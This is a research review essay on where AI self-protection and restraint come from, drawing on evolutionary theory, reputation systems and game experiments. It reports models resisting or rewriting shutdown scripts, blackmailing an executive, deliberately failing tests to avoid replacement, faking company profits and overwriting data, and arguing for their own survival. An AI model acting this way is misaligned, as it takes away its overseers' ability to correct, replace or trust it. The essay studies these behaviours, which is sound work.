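Selection and learning can produce the same average behaviour in different ways. Suppose ten agents share a computer, and five of them each take 10 units of other users' processor time while the rest take none. The average is 5. If the owner deletes four of the takers, one agent still takes 10 units, and the average falls to 1.7. If the owner instead retrains all five to take a third as much, they take about 3 units each, and the average also falls to 1.7.

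The biologist Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, shows that both processes fit one equation:

Δθ = **M****f** + **b** + ξ.

Here Δθ is the change in a set of traits or weights, and **f** measures how much performance improves as each of them changes. **M** rescales **f**, **b** covers influences such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise. Under natural selection, **M** describes how much the traits vary in the population, so selection can't change a trait that doesn't vary. In the simplest form of training, programmers set **M**, and a single model can change without competing against other models. Reinforcement learning still needs variation, but among one model's attempts instead of among models.

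So the biological models can still help predict which way behaviour moves if the score has the same structure as a payoff in the model, despite Drexler's point about what selection operates on. Frank presents his equation as a way of dividing up change, not as an empirical hypothesis, so it can't show that the same traits will be selected.

According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, the competitors in reinforcement learning are patterns of computation inside an AI model. A pattern gains influence when the actions it produces score well, whether or not those actions help keep the model in use.

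Staying in use matters when developers choose among finished versions of a model. According to the essay, developers usually judge these versions on evidence they didn't use in training, so they can catch models that only learned to exploit the training score. But a model that pursues release as a means to another goal has a reason to behave well during the tests.

Harmful traits can pass tests even if no model plans anything. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulated populations of models whose "beliefs" each had a test score and a separate real value. Models with better scores left more copies. When a tenth of the available beliefs came from a group that mostly scored well but did harm, these deceptive beliefs made up 32 per cent of the total by the end. Deception fell significantly only when the simulation combined evaluators that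 improved, tests that changed and a supply of new beliefs.

A discarded model version can still pass on its habits. Some developers now train separate specialist models and then teach a single model to imitate them all, so the specialists can pass on what they learned without ever reaching customers. The reinforcement learning textbook reports nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

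Customers most resemble the choosers in a biological market, because they can compare suppliers and leave. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, imitated such a market by letting models that earned more in games become more common. Without repeated meetings or enforceable agreements, this process eliminated the only model that sometimes cooperated. In a real market, losing customers does not change a model's weights. It affects behaviour only if the maker responds by retraining the model or running fewer copies of it.

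### What a track record describes

Reputation could make up for some of what single comparisons leave out, because a known cheat would lose later business. It suits software better than people in one respect: copies of a model share their weights, so when one copy cheats, customers of the other copies learn something about the ones they use. Suppose a maker earns 5 units from each of 1,000 customers, and cheating one of them brings in 10 more. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the cheating becomes known and everyone leaves, the maker can expect to lose 50 units. A trader with a single customer could expect to lose only 0.05 at the same odds.

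Partner choice works only if past behaviour is a good guide to future behaviour. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a model together with its stored instructions and memories and the way its operator presents tasks. They gave three models the same persona and the same memories of having resisted pressure, then tested them in 5,760 runs across 12 regulated fields. All three models had promised full compliance beforehand, but for some pairs, swapping one model for the other changed how often the agent followed the rules under pressure. For other pairs, it made no difference.

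An agent can therefore keep its name and good record after its operator replaces the model that earned that record. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) would still call it the same agent, because it places an agent's identity in its memory and code. It treats whether the agent behaves the same as a separate question, but customers who rely on a track record need to know that too.

Some agents don't exist long enough to have a reputation. *How to Count AIs* (2026) imagines an agent that makes seventeen copies of itself, and asks whether the law should treat them all as one agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes sub-agents that another agent creates for part of a job, and that often disappear when the job is done. Those that disappear have no future business to lose, and the paper concludes that no sanction reaches the agent itself.

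### When a new name costs nothing

A longer-lived agent may be able to escape a bad reputation by changing its name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) studies this problem on the early internet. In its model, strangers meet in random pairs and play what amounts to the donation game with *b* = 2 and *c* = 1. Everyone can look up what each name has done, but anyone can take a new name for free. If people trust newcomers, a player can cheat, gain 1 extra unit, change its name and start again.

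People can deter cheats from returning under new names by making newcomers "pay their dues". Newcomers must cooperate with established players, who sometimes give nothing in return. If players stay for ten rounds on average, established players must withhold cooperation in about 58 per cent of their meetings with newcomers to make cheating and renaming unprofitable. This lowers average payoffs by about 5 per cent, and honest newcomers bear most of the loss. Friedman and Resnick proved that in large populations where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better. Graser and colleagues found that lasting partnerships begin with rounds in which no one gives, and these rounds work like the dues.

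An entry fee would also deter name changes, but a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may keep poor newcomers out. Friedman and Resnick preferred to give each person one permanent pseudonym per community, using encryption so that not even the issuer could link it to the person. That solution works only if the issuer can tell people apart. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that operators can duplicate an AI agent's abilities at almost no cost, and that no current standard guarantees that two agents are distinct.

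*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models how a good reputation can also tempt an agent to steal, because it brings more business and therefore more money to take. Suppose an agent earns 5 per cent of the money it handles but could steal half of it, and that starting again under a new name costs 90 units. If it handles 100 units a round, theft would bring in 50, which is less than the new name costs. If it handles 1,000, it earns 50 a round honestly or gains 410 by stealing, after paying for the new name. Theft then pays if the agent can rebuild its business after no more than seven rounds without income. If it must also put down a deposit of 20 per cent of the money it handles, which it loses by stealing, theft pays only if it can rebuild after no more than three.

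### Tying the record to someone who can lose

Markets for AI agents already have public reputation systems. One, ERC-8004, records agents' identities and customers' ratings on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 170,000 registered agents on three blockchains. Only 3 to 15 per cent, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file with at least one live service. Between 59 and 91 per cent of reviewers showed signs of being fake identities acting together, and creating or ruining a reputation would typically cost less than six cents. Identities can also be transferred, so a buyer could acquire a good record without earning it.

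Better rules could make such fraud more expensive. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites a proof that fake identities can defeat any reputation rule that treats all participants alike, while some rules that give certain participants a special role can resist them. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule of the second type, which rates a seller by tracing payments that connect it to sellers the buyer already trusts. In simulated attacks, manipulating these ratings cost 20 per cent of what the targeted buyers spent, and was about 23 times as hard as under a standard method.

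Such ratings still describe only a name, not who or what is behind it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes linking every agent to a verified person, so that others can disregard a hundred endorsements from one owner. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) considered such schemes too new to judge. If they work, reputation would affect the agent through its owner, who has something to lose and can retrain or replace it.

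A maker's name can serve a similar purpose. A well-known company can't cheaply abandon its brand, and it can change every copy of its model at once. But customers attach one name to thousands of behaviours, and few will stop using an excellent product because it treated a stranger badly. A maker also has limited control over operators who add their own instructions, and none over people who download a model with public weights and run it under another name.

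### Where to expect self-protection and where restraint

The biological conditions for restraint lead to different predictions for each stage. After pretraining, a model should show self-protection and restraint about as often as the characters it imitates do, because nothing has yet favoured one over the other.

Training should most often select for self-protection but not restraint when it uses reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. An interrupted task scores nothing, and people harmed by the agent's work can't lower the score. The effect should be strongest in long tasks where the agent can influence whether it gets interrupted. It should be close to zero when a model answers a mathematics question in one go, because its answer can't affect whether it keeps running.

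Preference training will probably produce restraint toward the user and anyone else the answer would obviously harm, but it probably won't reduce harm that raters can't see. It selects only weakly for self-protection, because each episode ends after one answer and raters may mark down answers in which the model objects to being switched off.

Agents that train together should learn restraint toward partners who can recognise them, leave and find someone better. That restraint needn't extend to people outside the group. Where agents can't leave or remember each other, and each is rewarded only for its own payoff, they should learn to take as much as they can.

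Developers who choose among versions of an AI system can select for restraint and willingness to stop, to the extent that their tests detect these traits. If they choose mainly by how much work each version completes, they may favour the versions that are hardest to interrupt. Customers will probably favour agents that treat them well, but may also end up keeping the ones that are hardest to replace.

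Self-protection and restraint should appear together when an agent keeps the same identity over time, its owner loses money if its reputation suffers, and the people it could cheat also decide whether to use it. A booking agent that needs both hotels and travellers to accept it would meet these conditions. To stay in business, it would have to avoid overcharging travellers or demanding so much from hotels that they left, but it would have no such reason to avoid harming the hotels' neighbours.

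## Where self-protective behaviour in AI models comes from

Training on checkable tasks should favour agents that avoid interruption. Since 2025, researchers have often seen AI models resist shutdown or replacement in tests, but task training isn't the only possible cause.

Several explanations of resistance are possible, and they make different predictions. Resistance could be a means to finishing a task, as in Omohundro's argument, whether the model learned this from rewards or works it out on the spot. The model could be imitating what people have written about survival and rebellious machines. Or resistance could come from a self-image, where training teaches the model to describe itself in a certain way and the model then protects whatever fits the description.

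| Explanation | When resistance should be strongest | What should remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Means to finishing a task | Stopping would leave a job undone | Finishing the job, or handing it to someone who will |
| Imitation of human text | The situation resembles a story about a threatened person or machine | Different stories in training, or a situation unlike a story |
| Taught self-image | The change would end what the model calls itself | Letting that thing continue elsewhere |

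### Shutdown scripts and blackmail

In 2025, Palisade gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Chin reports that OpenAI's o3 model disabled or rewrote the script in 79 of 100 runs when its instructions didn't tell it to allow shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when they did. Claude and Gemini models almost always let the script run.

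This looks like a means to finishing a task, since the script would have stopped the model before it reached the remaining problems. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda suggested that the cause was conflicting instructions. When Palisade then specified that allowing shutdown took priority over everything else, most models resisted less, but Grok 4 still interfered about 90 per cent of the time. According to *Existential Indifference* (2026), the tests covered more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, and the highest rate was 97 per cent. Unclear instructions can therefore explain most of o3's behaviour, but not Grok 4's.

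Models also resisted shutdown more when Palisade told them they would never run again. The models may have copied a fear of death from human text. But the task explanation also fits, because a model that runs again could still finish the problems later.

Anthropic's blackmail scenarios, also from 2025, put 16 models in charge of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down later that day and was having an affair. Several models threatened to reveal the affair. The researchers had removed gentler options, and they had not seen such behaviour in real use. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) objects that the test may measure problem-solving rather than self-protection if a harmful act is the only way for a model to keep pursuing its goal. Some models also cited the company's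 interests instead of their own.

### Changing what the agent stands to lose

Later tests vary one feature of a situation at a time, which makes it easier to compare explanations. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) describes 142 scenarios in which a simulated person leaves an AI agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to report its own fault or hand its work to a replacement. The study used another AI model to judge the agent's behaviour and fixed rules to check which tools the agent had used. Across 15 models, agents protected themselves in 26 per cent of episodes.

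The agents sometimes cited their own fate and sometimes cited the task, and a different change to the scenario reduced each. When the agent faced restrictions instead of permanent deletion, it cited its own fate in 3 per cent of all episodes, down from 10 per cent, and still cited the task in 12 per cent. When the researchers instead made the work less likely to fail without the agent, it cited the task about half as often and its own fate as often as before. Neither reason alone accounts for both results.

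An agent's stated reason may not be its real one, so Zhang and colleagues also compared scenarios that differed only in who or what was at stake. Agents deliberately gave wrong answers in a short knowledge test in 24 per cent of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5 per cent when it would not. It is hard to explain this self-protection as a means to finishing the task, because the agents were failing the test they had been given.

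Other comparisons, however, indicate that some apparent self-protection is a more general reluctance to lose something useful. A coding agent that had to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10 per cent of episodes, but it resisted in 54 per cent when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Agents also opposed a cost cut at least as often when it would remove an ordinary tool (64 per cent) as when it would remove the agent itself (51 per cent).

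The rates varied widely between models. Gemini 4 Argon protected itself in 4 per cent of episodes and the older Gemini 3.1 Pro in 64 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates, but Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 61 per cent. In 43 per cent of Haiku's cases it handed the decision back to the person, which the researchers counted as delay because the person had already delegated it, though handing a decision back can be reasonable. Still, if every capable agent with a goal resisted in proportion to its ability, the newest models should have had the highest rates, but two of them had some of the lowest.

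### Before and after reinforcement learning

The best way to separate the effects of task training from those of imitation would be to test the same model before and after reinforcement learning on long tasks whose results can be checked. Existing comparisons come close, but each changes something else or uses a different kind of training.

An early study pointed towards training as a cause. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Ethan Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that models with more training on human preferences expressed a stronger wish to avoid shutdown. But those models were trained on raters' choices rather than on task completion, and they were only answering a questionnaire.

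*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Anthropic's own models resorted to blackmail. The researchers considered three explanations: safety training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, the behaviour had spilled over from other training, or safety training had left a gap that the model filled with expectations from pretraining. They favour the last. Most of the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chats in which the model used no tools, so it gave the model little guidance for running a company's email. In a related scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a name other than Claude.

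They then trained models on stories in which AI behaves well and invented documents about Claude's principles. None of the stories was about blackmail, but the best mixture cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Anthropic publicly blamed the blackmail on internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

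Training on better stories about AI reduces misbehaviour, but this doesn't prove that bad stories caused it. Training on conversations in which the model advised users about their own ethical dilemmas also worked, and those contained no stories about AI. Kutasov and colleagues also cite the effect of further reinforcement learning on several versions of a model. Misbehaviour fell in all of them, including one that had seen none of the new documents. But this reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, so it is weak evidence about what happens when training rewards finishing jobs.

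A team at Google DeepMind compared production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that, after pretraining, had only learned to reproduce example answers, with no reinforcement learning of their own. They scored very similarly on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests and a programming task that offered a chance to cheat. If reinforcement learning were the main source of such behaviour in these models, the production versions should have done clearly worse. However, the team didn't score self-protection separately.

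In a follow-up, Google DeepMind researchers traced blackmail to the example answers used in training. They trained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo, another developer's model. Gemini 3 Flash still blackmailed if Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but not if the answers were the ones Olmo had learned from. About 540 of the prompts involved role-play, and swapping only those answers was enough to introduce or remove the behaviour. Deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. The researchers think Gemini blackmails because it tends to play roles, and that the examples pass on this tendency.

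This supports the view that the behaviour comes from imitating another model as well as people. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote the example answers, had itself been trained with reinforcement learning. A habit that one model learns from rewards could therefore pass to the next through example answers, and testing only the second model would wrongly suggest that reinforcement learning played no part.

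*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) asked 23 models to judge whether a system with slightly better test scores should replace an existing one. Each model judged 1,000 such cases twice, once as the existing system and once as the proposed replacement. If a model chose to keep the existing system in the first role but replace it in the second, it was not judging by the test scores alone. Thirteen of the 23 did this in more than 40 per cent of cases, and the rates ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 78 per cent for a version of Grok 4.

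The ordinary version of Qwen3-30B reversed itself in 77 per cent of cases, while a version built on the same base and trained to reason with reinforcement learning did so in 33 per cent. Thinking before answering may explain the whole difference, because the smaller Qwen3-8B went from 86 to 42 per cent when the researchers switched its reasoning on without changing its weights. The lower rate in the Qwen3-30B reasoning version may therefore not be evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning adds self-protection.

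These comparisons give little support to the prediction that task training favours self-protection. They don't refute it either, because none isolated training in which an agent could prevent its own interruption.

### Teaching a model what it is

A person has one body, so it is usually clear what a person would be protecting. A language model could mean several things by "I", including its weights, the program now running, its whole model family, its goal or its preferences. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (October 2026), Hao and Ho taught five models each of these answers separately, producing 25 versions. Each version learned from 1,200 short dialogues about what it was and when it would cease to exist. The researchers removed anything in the dialogues that expressed a preference, an intention or a value judgement.

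They then proposed changes that would end one of the five things and leave the others alone. Models that had learned to identify with their weights rejected the deletion of those weights 45 percentage points more often than before. The increase was 52 points for the running program, 27 for the family, 24 for preferences and only 8 for the goal. Resistance to ending the other things fell in 14 of 20 comparisons. The lessons had changed what the models protected without making them more resistant in general.

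The versions also treated copies as the self-image explanation predicts. Those that identified with their weights accepted shutdown 74 per cent of the time when an identical copy would replace them, but only 18 per cent of the time when the replacement was an unrelated system. The original models accepted shutdown 47 per cent of the time for the copy and 58 per cent for the unrelated system. Both replacements could do the work equally well, so the models had no task-related reason to prefer one. When Hao and Ho gave the trained models control over a successor, the models tended to build it as a continuation of themselves.

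Migliarini and colleagues saw something similar in models given no special training. Calling the replacement a fine-tuned version of the existing system cut reversals in the Qwen3-30B reasoning model from 33 to 17 per cent, while calling it a competitor raised them slightly. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted being replaced by its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89 per cent of trials, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27 per cent, although Claude had the stronger results.

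Hao and Ho's dialogues defined when the model would end but never suggested that ending was bad, so a self-image doesn't explain why a model resists ending. The models must have learned earlier that ending is bad, most plausibly from human writing, where the end of a self is nearly always a loss. On this reading, models resist ending because they imitate human writing, and their self-image determines what they resist. The evidence consists of choices between written options, so it is unclear how far agents with real tools would act on such choices.

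Developers can also teach the resistance itself. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) describes a small model trained on single answers that gave first-person reasons to keep it running, such as the working relationships that would be lost. The model then argued for its own survival in new situations. As a university help-desk assistant, it recommended keeping itself available during an account migration, even though the user kept asking for a short incident note. A company might cause the same behaviour by accident if it trained an assistant to stress how well it knows its customers.

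### Is the model playing a part?

Many of these scenarios resemble thrillers, and a model trained on thousands of thrillers may simply be continuing the story. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) report in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* that simulated "self-preservation" emerged in an experiment on 12 models with long prompts. They argue that such models only recombine traces of meaning in human language.

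This objection is especially strong against *Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026). In its main test, 20 models faced 1,000 choices between accepting a likely shutdown and protecting themselves by harming others. Each model wrote a visible line of thought for users and a hidden "inner thought", and made a choice in each. GPT-5-Chat chose harm in 1 per cent of its visible thoughts and 93 per cent of its hidden ones. Lu and colleagues treat the hidden choice as closer to what guides the model, but asking for a secret thought alongside a respectable public one comes close to asking the model to play a two-faced character. One Qwen model chose harm more often in its visible thoughts (25 per cent) than in its hidden ones (1 per cent), which makes little sense if the hidden text reveals its real motives.

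Lu and colleagues also had four models manage a company's accounts under threat of dismissal if losses continued. None faked a profit in the two good years, but by the third year of losses the models did so in 14 of 20 runs, and some overwrote the original data. This is more worrying because the models acted through tools. The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the threat, because an agent that only wanted to please the board would also have had no reason to fake a profit in the good years.

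Zhang and colleagues conclude that awareness of testing is unlikely to be the main cause of self-protective behaviour. If models were merely playing along with tests, they should misbehave most when they recognise one. The researchers cite Anthropic's scenario, in which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55 per cent of the runs where it described the situation as real and 6.5 per cent of those where it called it a test. In their own experiments, telling agents that they were in an evaluation lowered self-protection only from 68 to 60 per cent.

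Neither result rules out role-play, since a model playing a character wouldn't call the scenario a test. Role-play would explain the behaviour but not make it harmless, because an agent that cancels its own shutdown to stay in character has still cancelled it. If role-play is the cause, resistance should be rare in dull office work and more common in dramatic situations. However, Zhang and colleagues' agents resisted most, at 69 per cent, when deciding whether to give up access or computing power, which is a fairly dull decision.

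### Restraint in the same models

Most of these tests measure self-protection alone or mix it with restraint. A model that refuses to blackmail the executive may still object to its shutdown by polite email. The fall in Claude's blackmail rate is therefore evidence that training on principles and stories taught restraint, but it doesn't show whether the models became less self-protective. The choices models made in Lu and colleagues' study are similarly ambiguous, since a model can choose harm because it strongly protects itself or because it cares little about the people it would hurt.

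The way developers teach restraint affects how well it carries over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing after training on similar scenarios, but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those scenarios. With an earlier model, they found that training on examples of good conduct alone lowered misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent, while examples in which the model also reasoned about its values lowered it to 3 per cent.

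One older study, *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, August 2025), measured the two traits separately. It placed models in a simulated world where agents use up energy as they act and die when they run out. It gave them no instruction to survive. In one experiment, two agents stood side by side with little energy and no source of more. Each could attack the other and take its energy, share its own, or do neither. In another, an agent was told to cross lethal poison to fetch treasure. The table shows results for four of the eight models.

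| Model | Attacked the other agent | Shared energy | Followed orders into the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

All four combinations of self-protection and restraint occurred. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed both, usually avoiding the poison and never attacking. Gemini 2.5 Pro walked into the poison every time but attacked in half the trials. If self-protection and a lack of restraint had a single cause, they should have appeared together more consistently.

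The rates move in steps of a sixth, which suggests only about six trials for each model. The models are also old, and the prompt's wording mattered a great deal. GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83 to 17 per cent when the prompt called the situation a game. Agents that avoided the poison did not necessarily put survival before the task, because the poison apparently killed agents before they reached the treasure. Those that went in got only about half as far as on a safe route.

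In the two-agent trials, an attacker also had no reputation to lose, because there was no third agent to hear about the attack and no later partner who could refuse to deal with the attacker.

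## Whether artificial agents learn restraint when partners can choose, remember and punish

Masumori and Ikegami's simulated world lacked partners who can go elsewhere, records of past behaviour, and punishment. Other researchers have given artificial agents these features, mostly in experiments that use the donation game or the closely related prisoner's dilemma. In both games, cheating pays better whatever the other player does, so cooperating is a form of restraint.

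### Agents that start from nothing

Agents that have never seen human text make the cleanest test, because any restraint they show must come from the game. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) used reinforcement learning to train populations of such agents, each rewarded only for its own payoff. The payoffs were those of the donation game with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, plus 1 unit per player per game. Each agent saw every other agent's latest move, picked a partner, and then cooperated or cheated. The chosen partner could not refuse to play.

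Agents paired at random quickly learned to cheat and never learned anything else. When agents could pick their partners, most games ended in mutual cooperation after about 15,000 episodes of training.

Partner choice initially left cooperators worse off and only later helped them. At first the agents cheated everyone. By about 2,500 episodes they were getting better at spotting cooperators, and used this to find victims. From about 5,000 episodes, agents that had been easy victims learned to cheat back when a known cheat picked them. Exploitation then became less rewarding, and by 10,000 episodes mutual cooperation was the most common outcome.

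The payoffs show why retaliation was necessary. Suppose every agent picks one partner per round, and an agent known for cooperating is also picked by one other agent. If both of its partners cooperate, it earns 3 + 3 = 6, while a cheat that nobody picks earns only 4, from its one victim. But if the agent that picks the cooperator is a cheat, the cooperator earns 3 + 0 = 3, which is less than the 4 it could earn by cheating. A reputation for cooperating is therefore an advantage only when the agents it attracts mostly cooperate too.

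Agents that retaliated were penalized, as they are in Nowak and Sigmund's image scoring. Other agents saw only the latest move, so an agent that had just retaliated against a cheat looked like a cheat itself and got fewer partners in the next round. During part of the training, the agents that earned the most always cooperated and left retaliation to others. The result also depended on how often agents tried random moves. Agents that tried too few never reached cooperation, even after twice as many episodes, while those that tried too many passed through the early phases faster but cooperated less in the end.

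### Paying agents to punish

*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) added punishment. Groups of five agents played the prisoner's dilemma. After each round, an agent could punish its own partner, a player in someone else's game, or both, depending on the version. Agents gained reputation by cooperating or punishing cheats, and lost it by cheating or punishing cooperators. In half the versions, agents could use these reputations to choose partners.

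An agent that punished another lost 10 units, and its target lost 3. The researchers first gave agents 7 units for punishing a cheat, which left them 3 units worse off. No population learned to punish or settled on cooperation, even where punishing could improve an agent's reputation and so attract partners. The researchers then raised the reward to 12 units, which left agents that punished a cheat 2 units better off. Every population then learned to cooperate, including those with random partners.

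The payment therefore solved the second-order free-rider problem, which reputation had failed to do. But it came from outside, and a real market of AI agents would need someone to fund it. The unpaid version's failure is weaker evidence against partner choice, because training lasted only 2,000 episodes. Anastassacos and colleagues' agents were still cheating almost everyone at that point, although the episodes in the two studies are not directly comparable.

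Populations that could punish both partners and strangers cooperated most and learned to cooperate fastest, but they had the lowest total payoff because they kept punishing some cooperators as well as defectors. Populations that could punish only their own partners cooperated a little less but had the highest total payoff, because they had almost stopped punishing cooperators.

### Learning what a reputation is worth

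When an agent cheats a partner and the partner cheats it back, the effect is immediate, but a bad reputation takes longer to do harm. If an agent gives nothing to Ben, Ben's report lowers Carla's opinion of it, and several rounds later Carla gives it less. By then, many other things have also affected its payoff. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) placed a single learning agent among others that followed fixed rules, to test whether it could link such delayed losses to its earlier choices.

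Standard training methods failed whenever the best behaviour depended on the partner's reputation. They produced agents that treated everyone alike, and in one test the agents settled on giving almost nothing. In Lin and colleagues' method, the agent models how each of the others acts and assigns ratings, then calculates how changing its behaviour would affect those ratings and, through them, its own payoff. The agent learned to treat partners differently and earned 99 per cent of what full cooperation would have brought. When no pair met more than once, so that only reputation could link one round to the next, it earned 79 per cent.

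The same ability also made the agent better at cheating. An agent that knows exactly what its reputation is worth will protect it only until it can gain more by cheating. In a prisoner's dilemma against partners who used stern judging, the agent learned to exploit partners in good standing for the higher payoff.

### An early test on language models

Language models learn habits from human text, so they can begin these games by cooperating. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2025), which first appeared in 2024, reports the best-known early test. Twelve copies of one model each started with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, a donor decided how much to give up, and the recipient got twice that amount. Donors could see how much the recipient had given, and to which agent, in its last turn as donor. They could also see how much that second agent had given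 to a third before that, and so on for up to three steps.

The six richest agents then survived into the next generation, joined by six new ones that had read the survivors' strategies. This repeated for ten generations. Donations tended to rise among copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fall among copies of GPT-4o, while Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no clear trend. The Claude agents were more generous from the start, and generous ones were more likely to survive, which suggests that they were helping others who gave. When Vallinder and Hughes let agents spend resources to punish others, only the Claude societies became richer.

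Five runs of the same model could end very differently, so small early differences mattered a great deal. All three models are now old, and their makers no longer rank in the same order.

### Why better reasoners cheat strangers

In 2025 several groups of researchers reported that models trained to reason at length cooperated less in social dilemmas than ordinary chat models did. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, show how this can happen by quoting what a small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, wrote before its moves. In their game, mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual cheating pays 1 each, and a cheat who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating earns 3*p* on average and cheating earns

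5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 4*p* + 1.

The second figure is larger for every *p*, so the model cheated.

The calculation is correct for a single round, but Qwen3-8B was playing 30 rounds against a partner that responded to its moves. Jung and colleagues then added a sentence to the instructions reminding the model that the best move in one round may not give the highest total. With the reminder, the gap between its cooperation rates with generous and exploitative partners rose from 53 to 80 percentage points. The same sentence did not help Llama-3.1-8B, a chat model that was easy to exploit because it cooperated with exploiters at least as readily as with generous partners.

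In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a real incentive has the same effect as a reminder. Their agents played a donation game in which no pair met twice, so recipients could not repay donors. The four models the researchers classed as reasoning models gave nothing in this game, but gave in 69 to 100 per cent of rounds when recipients could broadcast comments about donors to the whole group.

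They mostly stopped giving again when they knew which round would be the last. Nobody can reward a gift made in the final round, so a self-interested player gives nothing then. A gift in the round before can't earn anything either, because everyone will refuse to give in the last round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Some chat models kept giving anyway. GPT-4o mini had also given in 36 per cent of rounds when there was no gossip, although a self-interested player would have given nothing.

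Better reasoning therefore makes models follow the incentives more closely, so they cheat where cheating pays and cooperate where it doesn't. However, Zhu and colleagues told each agent to pursue its own long-term payoff, so an agent that gave nothing was also following instructions. The zeros show that these models had no restraint strong enough to override that instruction, but not how they would treat strangers without it.

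### Four ways to make cooperation pay

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison. It had six models play four social dilemmas, again with instructions to maximise their own points. In single games, all the recent models cheated nearly every time, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. By this measure, the gap between reasoning and other models had closed because the others now cheated too.

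Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules in four ways:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again, with an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one.
- **Reputation:** players get a new random partner each round and see a record of that partner's recent moves.
- **Mediation:** players can hand their move to a mediator with a published rule, such as cooperating only if everyone has handed over their move.
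- **Contracts:** players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. In the table, 0 is what players earn if everyone cheats and 100 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

| Rules | Six models equally common | After selection for payoff |
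|---|---|---|
| Single game | 7 | 2 |
| Repetition | 59 | 99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32 | Not tested |
| Reputation, plus records of the partner's earlier partners | 23 | Not tested |
| Mediation | 70 | 100 |
| Contracts | 80 | 100 |

Selection for payoff drove out cooperators in single games (first row), which fits Hendrycks's argument that competition breeds selfishness. When partners could respond, through repeated play, mediation or contracts, the same selection drove out cheats (other rows).

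The payoffs in *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma show why repetition was enough to make cooperation the better choice. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 2 a round, mutual cheating gives each 1, and cheating a cooperator gives the cheat 3. With an 80 per cent chance of continuing after each round, a match lasts five rounds on average, so two cooperators can expect 10 each. If an agent cheats in the first round and its partner never cooperates again, it can expect 3 + 4 × 1 = 7. When the models cooperated, the reasons they gave were mostly about their own payoff and the best strategy.

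A high average score can hide large differences between players. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 114, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 56 and GPT-4o scored 45. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in these games, a weakness that mattered less once selection had made the occasional cheats rarer. Contracts and mediators also rely on rules that the players can't break, so players bound by them are more like partners who visibly can't cheat than partners who have chosen not to.

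### Why reputation did worst

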